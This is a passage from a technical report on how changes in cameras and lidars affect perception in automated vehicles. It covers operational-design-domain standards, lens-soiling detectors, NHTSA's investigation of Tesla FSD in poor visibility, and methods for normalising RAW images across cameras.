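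Average precision (AP) can fail to show this loss because it depends on the order of the confidence values. If a change lowers all of them without altering their order, AP stays the same, but a car with a fixed threshold would miss the objects whose values fell below it. Engineers who test a new sensor therefore need to count missed objects at the threshold the car uses, as well as calculate AP.

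The overlap threshold can similarly turn a poorly placed box into a miss. Cui and colleagues compared detections with the number of lidar beams that fall within a target's height. For cars within 20 metres, the detected and true boxes overlapped by 11 to 18 percentage points more with 67.5 beams than with 4.5, depending on the detector. Beam counts were more weakly linked to whether the detector found the object at all, and that link was not statistically significant. With fewer beams, a detector may still find the car but draw a box that overlaps the true one too little to pass a strict benchmark.

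Tracking software can amplify the loss of confidence, because it may wait for several detections in a row before it accepts an object. If it needs three and the detections are independent, a pedestrian with an 84 per cent chance of detection in each frame is accepted 59 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent per frame, that falls to 12.5 per cent. Real consecutive frames resemble one another, so a pedestrian missed in one is more likely to be missed in the next.

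## Why do operating-domain taxonomies rarely record sensor condition?

Changing the sensor can hurt a detector's performance more than changing the type of road. In Liu and colleagues' tests, moving a camera detector between city and highway lowered its score by about two points. In Fang and colleagues' simulated streets, replacing a 64-beam lidar with a 32-beam one lowered the score by 36 points. The detectors and scores differ, so the comparison is rough. Yet the standard lists that manufacturers use to describe where a car may drive itself cover road types in detail and contain almost nothing about sensors.

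*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) set out one such list for the British standards body BSI, as PAS 1883. It informed the international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023. Both are meant for cars with level 3 or 4 automation, which drive themselves only under certain conditions.

### What the taxonomies list

Both documents sort operating conditions into three classes. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as lanes, junctions, road signs, tunnels and the road surface. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the "subject vehicle", the automated car itself.

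To write an ODD, an engineer goes through the attributes and states which values the car can handle. PAS 1883 includes an example from the Capri project's trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The example allows the vehicle to operate in shared spaces, by day or night, in winds up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 millimetres per hour and light or moderate snow, but it doesn't mention cameras or lidars.

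Several attributes in PAS 1883 do concern things that disturb sensors. For daytime driving, it lists the sun's elevation in degrees and whether the sun is in front of, behind or beside the car. Artificial light includes street lamps and oncoming headlights. The standard requires rainfall in millimetres per hour, along with the averaging period and area, because rain can vary within seconds and tens of metres. It classifies snowfall by visibility, which is less than 500 metres in heavy snow. The particles it lists include fog, sand, dust, smoke and volcanic ash.

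The notes show that Khastgir had sensors in mind. According to one, visibility, a measure based on human sight, applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. According to another, a mirage on the road can affect perception. But these attributes describe the surroundings, and the specification has no attributes for the state of the sensor.

The 2020 list requires only one attribute for the subject vehicle, its speed. A manufacturer may add fixed routes or abilities such as changing lanes, and a note suggests that listing abilities could help describe a car whose abilities are reduced after an internal fault. Nothing else in the list is closer to sensor condition. The table matches sensor-side changes with their nearest attributes.

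| Sensor-side change | Nearest attribute in PAS 1883 (2020) | What that attribute describes |
|---|---|---|
| Flare | Sun elevation and position, artificial light | The light source |
| Drops on the lens | Rainfall | Water falling through the air |
| Dirt on the lens | Sand and dust, contamination of the road surface | Dirt in the air or on the road |
| New exposure or ISP settings | None | – |
| Different lidar or beam count | None | – |
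| Calibration drift | None | – |
| Ageing of a lens or laser | None | – |

ISO 34503 keeps the three classes, and none of its attribute headings concerns sensors. An annex on "operational design conditions" extends the ODD to aspects inside the vehicle. However, the annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can comply with the standard without recording anything about those aspects.

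The scope of ISO 34503 also states that it "does not cover the monitoring requirements of the ODD attributes". Under the standard, the car should still compare its current surroundings with its ODD, so that it can hand over control or stop safely before it leaves the permitted conditions. PAS 1883 (2020) required the system to monitor itself as well as the ODD attributes, but the corresponding ISO clause mentions only external conditions.

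Later revisions have not added sensor condition. BSI's *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025) turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using the ISO standard and removed the material that the standard had superseded. BSI lists additional attributes for motor vehicle types and vulnerable road users, such as cyclists. According to the scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the additions also include detailed examples of how wind and rain vary over space and time. None of these announced additions concerns sensors. ISO lists the first edition of ISO 34503, from August 2023, as the published version.

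### The case for leaving sensors out

An operating-domain taxonomy has to serve people who didn't build the vehicle. A city council might use one to specify a driverless bus service before it knows which company will win the contract. The council can require every bidder's bus to operate in rain of 10 millimetres per hour, but it can't sensibly specify an image-processing setting, because one bidder may use five cameras and another may rely mostly on lidar. A taxonomy that listed every kind of sensor part would also need constant revision as the parts changed.

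ISO 34503 also requires an ODD that the people supervising a car, such as a driver or remote dispatcher, can understand. Shakeri (2024), in *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which under its 2023 conditions drove at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on German motorways with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels. It handed control back to the driver in heavy rain, thick fog or roadworks. A driver can check nearly all of these conditions through the windscreen, but can't see that a camera has turned by half a degree.

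If the ODD required good sensor condition, a manufacturer could also use that requirement to treat any crash with a dirty lens as outside the design. If the ODD includes light rain and doesn't mention the lens, the manufacturer remains responsible for whatever light rain does to the cameras. Manufacturers would have less room to avoid responsibility if the car had to recognise when it leaves its ODD and respond safely, as ISO 34503 intends. But then an entry for sensor condition would be useful only if the car could detect dirt on its own lens.

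Finally, engineers already have other standards for sensor problems, and a second set of rules in the ODD could contradict them.

### Who is responsible for which change?

Most of this work falls under two standards. ISO 26262, on functional safety, addresses hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as when a lidar stops sending data. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. The circumstance that exposes the weakness is called a triggering condition. For example, a working camera that can't see through fog has a performance limit, and the fog is the triggering condition.

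The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which the car should work, and safety engineers then use two standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to look for ways it might fail in those conditions. Possenti and colleagues assign the hardware, calibration and software faults in their taxonomy mainly to ISO 26262 and the environmental ones to ISO 21448. Their mapping, which they call indicative, can be used to place individual sensor changes under these standards.

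Flare fits the scheme best. Even a healthy lens produces ghosts and veiling glare when a low sun shines into it. This is a performance limit with the sun as its triggering condition, so it falls under ISO 21448. The ODD also has an entry for the sun's position, so a manufacturer could forbid driving towards a low sun. The scheme fits less well if the lens's anti-reflective coating has worn off. The same sun then causes more flare because the hardware has degraded, so ISO 26262 would also apply.

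Dirt on a lens or lidar window is also an environmental fault in Possenti and colleagues' taxonomy, so it belongs under ISO 21448. The ODD is much less useful here because mud from a wet day may still be on the camera on the next dry one, when the weather, light and road surface are all ideal. If the mud remains because a washer pump has failed, that failure is a malfunction under ISO 26262, although the effect on the image is the same.

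An ISP update is the hardest case. If a bug in the update leaves the picture half processed, ISO 26262 clearly applies. But if the new tone curve works as specified, the ISP has no fault. The perception model hasn't changed, and may still do well on the old pictures. Its poor accuracy on the new ones could count as a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, but engineers searching for triggering conditions usually think of situations on the road, not software releases. ISO 26262 also requires manufacturers to analyse the effects of changes to a product, which should catch the problem, provided someone runs the perception model on pictures from both ISP versions.

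Slow drift can start under one standard and end up under the other. Possenti and colleagues place calibration faults mainly under ISO 26262, but accept that miscalibration due to ageing may fall under either standard. Suppose a camera bracket's specification allows an angle error of 0.7 degrees, and the bracket has drifted by 0.5. The bracket is within tolerance, so it has not malfunctioned. But the error makes an object 50 metres away appear 0.44 metres from its true position, which is a performance limit. If the drift reaches 0.8 degrees, it exceeds the tolerance and becomes a malfunction.

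### What can fall between the documents

Dividing responsibility this way works if each team knows where the next one's duties begin, but each can reasonably assume that another has dealt with sensor changes. The team that writes the ODD may leave lens dirt to the sensor engineers, who may treat it as weather. The weather team may then work from the ODD's list, which covers dirt only in the air or on the road.

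Even a taxonomy built around sensors has this difficulty. Possenti and colleagues list a loosening mount as an environmental fault and misalignment caused by vibration as a calibration fault. The entries differ because a loosening mount makes the sensor's angle vary while the car drives, whereas the misalignment leaves a lasting offset. But one loose bracket could cause both, and the two entries lead to different standards.

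The argument that outsiders must be able to observe every ODD attribute is also weaker than it seems, because many sensor properties are easier to record than the weather. A software version or a lidar's model number is exact, and a workshop can read it in seconds. PAS 1883 notes that rainfall at the car can be much heavier than the average that a weather service reports. The argument holds for slow drift and slight defocus, but hardly for an ISP update or a replacement lidar.

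Omitting sensor condition affects testing because ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they have covered. Suppose a company's ODD has two road types and two times of day. The company has recorded 800 hours of driving, all with one type of camera, clean and correctly aligned. The table sorts those hours by scene and camera state.

| Scene | Original settings, clean and aligned | New ISP settings | Dirty lens | Half a degree out of line |
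|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, day | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| City, night | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway, day | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway, night | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company has data from all four scenes, so it has covered 100 per cent of its ODD, but only 4 of the 16 combinations of scene and camera state, or 25 per cent. More driving of the same kind won't raise that share. If the company adds rain to its ODD and records every scene again in the wet, while its drivers keep wiping the lens, it will have covered all eight scenes but still only a quarter of the combinations.

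The lower figure doesn't measure risk, because the conditions in the empty cells differ in how often they occur and how much harm they cause. A company that has kept the RAW data can fill the second column by processing the old recordings with the new ISP settings, instead of driving another 2,400 hours. A taxonomy with a sensor entry would at least show that the column is empty.

### The same road with different sensors

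Shakeri (2024), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), argues in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that the standards use the wrong name for their taxonomies. An operational design domain (ODD) belongs to one particular vehicle system and changes "with every alteration in sensor setup or system design decision". The lists in ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 describe the surroundings, which are the same for every vehicle, so Shakeri calls them taxonomies of the operational domain (OD), the whole range of conditions that vehicles may meet.

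The distinction is easy to express with sets. Each attribute has a set of possible values, and the OD contains every combination of them:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

With three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and two times of day, the OD has six members, such as "motorway, night". An ODD is the subset in which a given vehicle can drive safely. With s for the scene and c for the state of the sensors, as in the model x = g(s, c), the dependence becomes visible:

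ODD(c) = all scenes s in the OD that the vehicle can handle safely with sensors in state c

The taxonomy defines the possible scenes. A written operational design domain (ODD) then lists the scenes permitted under one sensor condition, usually without recording which one.

Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, show how the sensors determine the subset. They start from the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which requires a car driving at 130 km/h to have a detection range of at least 150 metres. They then measure the detection range of two sensor setups in the simulator CARLA.

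| Sensors | Range by day (m) | Range at night (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 | 135.0 |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 | 193.4 |

Both setups meet the requirement by day. At night, the camera alone falls 15 metres short, so a car with only a camera must exclude night driving at 130 km/h from its ODD, while a car that also has a lidar can keep it. The road, weather and speed are the same for both cars, and so is the meaning of the attribute "night".

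Eichenseer and colleagues also note that cameras from two suppliers respond differently to sun glare. An ODD condition such as "sun in front, 10 degrees above the horizon" may therefore be harmless for one camera and dangerous for another. A manufacturer that changes its camera supplier may have to change its ODD, even though no attribute in the taxonomy has changed value.

The DLR example treats the sensor setup as a design choice, but the same reasoning applies to the sensor's condition in use. Suppose the lidar alone determines the night range of 193.4 metres, and a film of dust forms on its window. If the film blocks 23 per cent of the light in each direction, the range also falls by 23 per cent, to 149 metres. The car is now outside the conditions it can handle at 130 km/h, but its written ODD still permits them.

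The ranges come from a brief simulation run mainly to demonstrate the method. Real ranges depend on the target and the detector, so the 23 per cent figure is only an illustration. Whatever the real figure, if the operating domain ODD(c) shrinks when the sensor condition c changes, a fixed list of permitted scenes is correct for only some sensor states.

The DLR argument supports leaving sensors out of the taxonomy, since a list of surroundings should contain only surroundings, although Shakeri's own example also includes the car's speed. But the argument also implies that an ODD without a stated sensor setup is incomplete. One solution is to leave the shared taxonomy unchanged and require each vehicle's ODD to name the sensors, software versions and tolerances for which it is valid.

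### Vocabularies that include the sensor

Engineers who want terms for sensor condition can take them from other fields. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) adapts the hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, to computer vision. In the original method, engineers combine the properties of each part of a plant with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". When they combine "less" with the flow through a pipe, they ask what could block it. CV-HAZOP does the same for light sources, the air, objects, the camera's optics and electronics, and the vision software. Combining "less" with a lens's transparency, for example, leads engineers to consider dirt on the lens.

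CV-HAZOP is a checklist of more than 900 hazards for judging test data. Zendel and colleagues used it to annotate two stereo vision datasets, including KITTI, and found that stereo programs did worse on the hazards than on average. The checklist directly addresses the problem in the coverage table, because an engineer can count the hazards for which a dataset has no picture. But it is a poor substitute for an ODD taxonomy, since few councils or drivers could use a list that long and technical.

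*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven factors that make a perception model's output uncertain. Sensor properties are a separate factor from the variety of scenes in the training data and the quality of the labels, so covering the scenes doesn't account for uncertainty from the sensor. But the seven factors are too coarse to record whether a car had the old tone curve or the new one.

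UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe. The safety case has to address both the ODD and sensor condition, including calibration and degraded performance, which reduces the risk that each team leaves a problem to another. But the standard doesn't provide a common scale for sensor condition, so two manufacturers can describe the same dirty lens in different terms.

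Of these vocabularies, Possenti and colleagues' taxonomy is the most detailed for car sensors. It sorts faults by cause into five categories. Each entry lists the fault's mechanism and symptom, the type of sensor, and the part or processing stage affected. The fifth category, synergistic faults, contains combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture and fogs up. The table counts the accompanying software's 94 fault-injection routines by category and sensor.

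| Category | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | 8 | 3 | 26 |
| Environmental | 13 | 10 | 11 | 34 |
| Calibration | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Software | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Synergistic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

An engineer using the software chooses a fault, one of four severity levels and the stretch of a recording where the fault should appear. A crack keeps the same shape throughout that stretch, while noise differs from frame to frame. For gradual faults such as laser ageing, the severity can rise step by step. For every frame, the software records the fault, its category, the affected part and the severity. A developer could use these labels to add columns for sensor condition to a coverage table like the one above.

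The toolkit changes finished pictures and doesn't process RAW data, so it can imitate the symptoms of an ISP fault but can't show what a particular company's new ISP settings would do. The taxonomy's entries for image processing are all failures, such as incomplete demosaicing or a wrong white balance, and none covers an update that works as intended. A lidar from a new supplier isn't a fault either. A list of faults leaves out both changes, though they are among those with the largest measured losses.

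ISO 34503 already lets a manufacturer add sensor entries to an ODD if they have a justified place in the hierarchy, don't conflict with existing attributes and come with an objective measurement. An entry under "subject vehicle" could name the permitted ISP versions and lidar models today. Dirt is harder to specify because the entry would need a limit, such as the share of the lens that may be covered. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated their severity levels against physically degraded sensors, so "moderate" dirt in their software doesn't correspond to a measured amount on a real lens. Before setting a limit for dirt, a manufacturer would have to find out how much its own detector can tolerate.

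## Can a vehicle tell that its own sensors have changed?

A limit on lens dirt is useful only if the car can measure the dirt while driving. Soiling detectors do this for cameras. They are small neural networks that detect mud, water or ice on the lens. The supplier Valeo has published several.

### Measuring the dirt on a lens

*SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) sorts lens soiling by how much of the view remains. Opaque soiling hides the scene completely, while transparent soiling blurs or bends the view but lets the scene's colours through. The category doesn't depend on the material, and water often counts as opaque. The network checks each picture for both kinds, so it can report either, both or neither.

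A positive result can start the cleaning system, which in Valeo's design sprays warm water on the lens. It can also lower the confidence attached to that camera's detections, or select a method for repairing the image.

Part of a soiled image is often still clean, so it helps to know where the dirt is. *SoildNet* (Das, 2019) divides an image of 1,280 by 768 pixels into 240 square tiles and labels each one clean, transparent or opaque. Other software can then keep using the clean tiles. The network takes up 478 kilobytes, small enough for a low-power chip in a car.

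One label per tile can mislead. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, give the example of a tile that scores 47 per cent for clean, 35 for opaque, 13 for semi-transparent and 5 for transparent. A system that uses only the highest score treats this tile as clean, although the three scores for dirt add up to 53 per cent. Their network therefore estimates how much of the tile each class covers:

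coverage = pixels of the class in the tile ÷ all pixels in the tile

In each tile, the coverages of the four classes add up to 1. The estimate for each class is typically off by about 0.1, so a tile that is 30 per cent mud might be estimated at 20 or 40 per cent. That is accurate enough to tell a few specks from a covered lens, but not to enforce an exact limit. Estimating coverage also takes about a tenth of the computing time of labelling every pixel.

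Das and colleagues also tested a version that gives each tile a single label. It was right for 91 per cent of clean tiles, 89 per cent of opaque ones, 70 per cent of semi-transparent ones and 58 per cent of transparent ones. It mostly confused one kind of soiling with another, and labelled fewer than 1 per cent of soiled tiles as clean. Clouds and areas overexposed by the sun often caused it to label clean tiles as soiled.

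### Why the published scores are probably too high

After training on pictures from all four of a car's cameras, SoilingNet classified almost every whole picture correctly. But the results cover 64,042 pictures, and the researchers had kept only about 30,600 out of training, so the test apparently included pictures used in training. SoilingNet did much worse on individual tiles. It found about 99 per cent of the soiled tiles, but three to four in ten of the tiles it flagged were clean, depending on the camera.

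A soiling detector can itself fail because of a sensor-side shift, such as an unfamiliar camera position. In a further experiment, Uřičář and colleagues trained SoilingNet on only the front and rear cameras, then tested it on all four. It misclassified 30 per cent of the clean images as soiled. Since it had made almost no such errors on the front and rear cameras, nearly all of them must have come from the side cameras, where the error rate works out at about 60 per cent.

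In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found imprecise labels and data leakage in WoodScape's public soiling pictures. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the training set, which inflates scores. Networks trained on a much smaller set of pictures that they selected did about as well in far less time. They also found that classifying tiles, though faster, gives less accurate results than labelling every pixel.

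*DRIVE-C* (2026) extends the task from dirt to camera health in general. The dataset contains ten driving scenarios, each in a clean version and with 12 kinds of degradation at five strengths, and labels them with a "Global Sensor Health Index". Its 610 clips average 128 frames, or about four seconds of driving. A network could learn from them to recognize a blurred picture, but the clips are too short to test whether it would detect blur that develops over months.

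### A rare fault produces mostly false alarms

Das biased SoildNet towards the answer "clean" because each false alarm wastes washer water that the driver has to replace. An intermediate version, Net-4, was biased further and raised fewer false alarms than SoildNet, but missed three times as many soiled tiles.

Suppose a fleet checks its lenses 100,000 times and the lens is dirty in 100 of those checks. The table applies the per-tile error rates from the two papers to these whole-lens checks.

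| Detector | Dirty lenses found | Dirty lenses missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-4 | 81 | 19 | 829 | 8.9% |
| SoildNet | 94 | 6 | 4,426 | 2.1% |
| TiledSoilingNet | 99 | 1 | 8,949 | 1.1% |

(TiledSoilingNet's rates come from different pictures and larger tiles, so the table doesn't show which network is best.)

Even Net-4 would be wrong in more than nine out of ten alarms, because clean lenses outnumber dirty ones by 999 to 1. If p is the share of checks with a dirty lens, d the share of dirty lenses found and f the share of clean lenses that set off an alarm, then:

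share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

On a salted winter road, where the lens is dirty in perhaps half of all checks, 95 per cent of SoildNet's alarms would be real. The detector may therefore be quite useful in winter, even if its false alarms make it a nuisance in summer, when dirty lenses are rarer.

Waiting for repeated detections also helps. If SoildNet had to detect dirt in three checks in a row before raising an alarm, and its errors were independent, it would still find 83 of the 100 dirty lenses and raise only about nine false alarms. But real errors are not independent, because a cloud that looks like mud in one frame will look like mud in the next. The delay from waiting matters little for drying mud but a great deal when a car drives into low sun at motorway speed.

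The right alarm threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm wastes a little water if it sets off a sensor wash, but it could cause a crash if it sets off an emergency stop on a motorway. A car may therefore need a much stricter threshold for stopping than for washing.

### Slow and uniform changes

A patch of mud on the lens is fairly easy to detect because it stays in the same place while the street moves past, and its blurred edge separates it from clean parts of the picture. Slight defocus or a new tone curve affects the whole picture, so there is no clean part to compare against. Such changes also resemble ordinary conditions. A worn lens coating lowers contrast much as haze does, and SoilingNet often misclassified motion blur from fast driving as transparent soiling.

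A monitor that keeps updating its baseline will also adapt to a gradual fault. Suppose a camera loses 0.02 per cent of its original sharpness every day, and the monitor raises an alarm when sharpness falls 5 per cent below the average of the previous 30 days. Sharpness is never more than about 0.3 per cent below that average, so the alarm never sounds, even though the camera has lost 7 per cent of its sharpness after a year. A monitor that compared each day with the camera's first day would raise the alarm after 250 days.

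Comparing a car's sensor output with a fixed reference can show that a sensor has changed only if the scenes are comparable. Images taken in a foggy November have fewer sharp edges than images taken in a clear June, even if the camera has not changed. The car could use a test pattern in a workshop, or the same stretch of road in similar light. Checking the software version can show that the image processing was updated, but not whether the perception model still works.

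### Checking one sensor against another

A vehicle can use a second sensor as the reference it otherwise lacks. If the lidar detects a car-sized object 30 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. Every detector misses some objects, so a single disagreement is weak evidence that a sensor has changed. The software has to count disagreements over many objects.

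Suppose the camera normally finds 95 per cent of the nearby vehicles that the lidar finds. Of 200 vehicles the lidar finds, the camera should find about 190, give or take three. If it finds only 160, something has clearly changed. But if a slight loss of focus lowers the rate from 95 to 94 per cent, it takes about 4,300 vehicles to distinguish the drop from chance. By then the weather and traffic will probably have changed too, and either could shift the rate by a percentage point.

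When two sensors disagree, a third can show which is at fault. But comparing sensors fails when one cause affects both. Fog, for example, weakens both cameras and lidars. If an update changes the image processing of every camera in the same way, the cameras will still agree, and only a lidar or radar could expose the error.

Developers could use *Occluded nuScenes* to test checks that compare data from different sensors, because other sensors recorded the same scenes as its soiled cameras. Most online recalibration already relies on such comparisons.

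### A degraded picture and a wrong answer

A soiling detector assesses the image, but safety depends on whether the perception model interprets that image correctly. In Ceccarelli and Secci's tests, most of the dirt pasted over street scenes hardly affected the six object detectors, so an alarm would often have correctly reported dirt that made little difference to driving. The opposite case is more dangerous. A new tone curve can make the model fail on a clean, sharp image, in which a soiling detector would find no dirt to report.

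Switching off only the dirty tiles doesn't fully solve the problem either. Uřičář and colleagues point out that many older vision methods work on one small area at a time, so engineers can disable them where the lens is dirty. A convolutional network combines information from across the picture, so dirt in one tile could change a detection in the clean tile beside it. In 2019, they knew of no research on how partial soiling affects such a network.

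A car needs independent evidence to tell that its model's output is wrong. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute. Alpamayo R1, a driving model that generates explanations of its plans, had the same stated confidence on noisy images as on clean ones. Tracking gives better evidence in some cases. A lorry 40 metres ahead can't vanish between two frames, so if it disappears from the model's detections, that suggests an error. But tracking can't reveal the error if the model never detected the lorry.

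### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's cars detect when visibility is too poor for their cameras. The investigation covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the four crashes that led it to open the investigation on 17 October 2024. The cars had entered areas with sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one of them killed a pedestrian.

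Tesla began removing radar from its sensor set in mid-2021. FSD now relies only on cameras, so it can't check their data against another type of sensor. With this change, Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's closing document for the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes NHTSA reviewed did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and alerted the driver late or not at all.

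Tesla started work on an updated detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed, which doesn't establish that it would have prevented those three. In the document opening its engineering analysis (2026), NHTSA extended its concern to the updated version and added six more incidents for review.

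These numbers can't be used to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The agency also built its list from crashes, so it leaves out every drive on which the detector warned the driver in time.

The case only partly concerns sensor-side shift. Fog and airborne dust are part of the scene and would obscure the road even for a perfect camera. Glare involves both the scene and the sensor, because the sun is in the scene but the flare forms in the camera. NHTSA's summaries don't include the number of crashes, out of the nine, that involved each condition. Condensation inside the camera housing is a purely sensor-side example. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article on the trade site Electrek, reports that this can occur and that the system sometimes fails to detect it. This is Electrek's claim, not an NHTSA finding.

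In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network receives values close to the sensor's RAW data. If so, it could recover contrast that ordinary image processing would compress away. It couldn't recover anything from pixels saturated by the sun, so "eliminates" is probably too strong.

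In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026 with 24 requests, NHTSA asked for a technical description of photon-counting. The agency also asked which cars have the feature, whether it would have helped in each crash, and how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The answer to the last question would measure the perception model directly and not just its alarm.

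Several of the requests concern the balance between missed faults and false alarms. NHTSA asks for the detector's thresholds and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases. It also wants a list of every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, with any resulting increase in missed cases. It asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying but real ones easier to overlook. The agency also asks for the delay at each step between the first appearance of an obstruction and the alert. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during each second of delay.

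The letter also requests all material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, but Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that it shows radar catching what cameras miss, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The same article quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar made the combined data worse. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. His objection partly applies to cross-checks too, because a radar that often reports objects that aren't there would raise many false alarms about the camera.

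Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about photon-counting, the radar document and the updates that reduced false alarms. The memo announces no findings or recall. The detector's counts of correct and false alarms were still due in August, but Tesla may ask NHTSA to treat them as confidential, in which case outsiders still couldn't calculate how often the detector's warnings are right.

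## Can one model be trained to work across sensors?

A car that detects a change in its sensors still needs a perception model that can use the new data. Developers can convert every sensor's data to a common form before the model receives it, train one model on data from many sensors, or adapt the model to each new sensor.

| Strategy | Data it needs | Changes it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the data | Examples from each kind of sensor, or an accurate simulation of them | Lost information; corrections of colour and brightness also can't undo a new camera position |
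| Train on many sensors | Labelled recordings from many sensors | Lost information; sensors unlike any in the training data |
| Adapt the model | Recordings from the new sensor, or its exact position and properties, and usually labels | Lost information; flare and other changes that pass before anyone can retrain |

### Converting RAW images

*RAWild* describes a method for making RAW images from different cameras look alike to a detector. It corrects brightness across the whole picture, then colour in each small area:

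output = M × g(input)

Here g is a tone curve, and M is a 3×3 colour matrix that depends on a pixel's position and brightness.

Each colour channel gets its own Bézier curve, a smooth curve whose shape depends on a few control points. With two movable points, p₁ and p₂, the curve would be:

g(t) = 3(1 − t)²t × p₁ + 3(1 − t)t² × p₂ + t³

The curve keeps black at 0 and white at 1. If p₁ is 1/3 and p₂ is 2/3, it changes nothing. Raising them to 0.6 and 0.9 brightens a coat from 0.05 to 0.09 and the road behind it from 0.10 to 0.17, so the difference between them grows from 0.05 to 0.08. A small network sets p₁ and p₂ for each picture from 64 numbers per channel that summarise pixel brightness. A dark picture from one camera and a bright one from another can therefore reach the detector with similar tones.

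A single curve can't correct a street where an orange lamp lights the pavement and white headlights light the road. The method therefore divides the picture into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, gives each cell eight colour matrices for different brightness levels, and blends between them. Each matrix can multiply a colour channel by 0.37 to 2.72, but can mix in only about 5 per cent of each of the other two. These limits prevent a bad prediction from ruining the picture, but they may also leave too little room to correct for a camera with very different colour filters.

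To show why such corrections matter, the researchers trained a plain RAW detector and then varied the colour temperature, exposure and bit depth of its test images, one at a time. Accuracy fell sharply in all three tests as the images moved away from the training settings. The detector had neither the curve nor the colour matrices, so these tests don't show whether the corrections would prevent the loss of accuracy.

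The evidence for the remedy comes from training and testing on two mixtures of images from different cameras. One combines daytime photographs from a Nikon with dark ones from a Canon. The other, Multi-RAW, combines images from three phones and an astronomy camera. The table gives mAP at overlap thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. RAW-Adapter, Dr.RAW and Dark-ISP are rival methods.

| Method | Two cameras, 0.5 | Two cameras, 0.75 | Multi-RAW, 0.5 | Multi-RAW, 0.75 |
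|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60.6 | 41.8 | 25.4 | 12.3 |
| RAW-Adapter | 65.4 | 43.7 | 23.3 | 10.3 |
| Dr.RAW | 66.6 | 47.5 | 25.7 | 12.0 |
| Dark-ISP | 64.2 | 43.6 | 26.0 | 10.6 |
| *RAWild* | 68.7 | 49.0 | 35.3 | 13.4 |

On Multi-RAW, the method scores 9 points higher than its best rival at the looser threshold. At the stricter threshold, it scores only one point higher than using no correction. The detector evidently finds more objects but places few additional boxes precisely.

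These results don't show how the method would perform on a camera absent from its training data. One phone, a OnePlus 5T, appears only in the test pictures, but the paper doesn't score it separately. The researchers note that RAW data with balanced labels from several cameras is scarce.

*UniISP*, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, includes a test on an unseen camera. Its network turns RAW data into a natural-looking picture and also passes some of its internal features to the detector. Trained only on low-light photographs from a Sony compact camera, the system scored 32.1 mAP on those from a Nikon. The same system scored 38.4 when trained on the Nikon, so the change of camera lowered its score by 6.3 points, or 16 per cent. The Sony-trained system was still within 2.1 points of a plain RAW detector trained on the Nikon.

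No plain detector was tested on the same transfer from Sony to Nikon, so it's unclear whether the conversion helped. The method also needs matching pairs of RAW and finished pictures for training, which are hard to collect in large numbers.

### Training on several lidars

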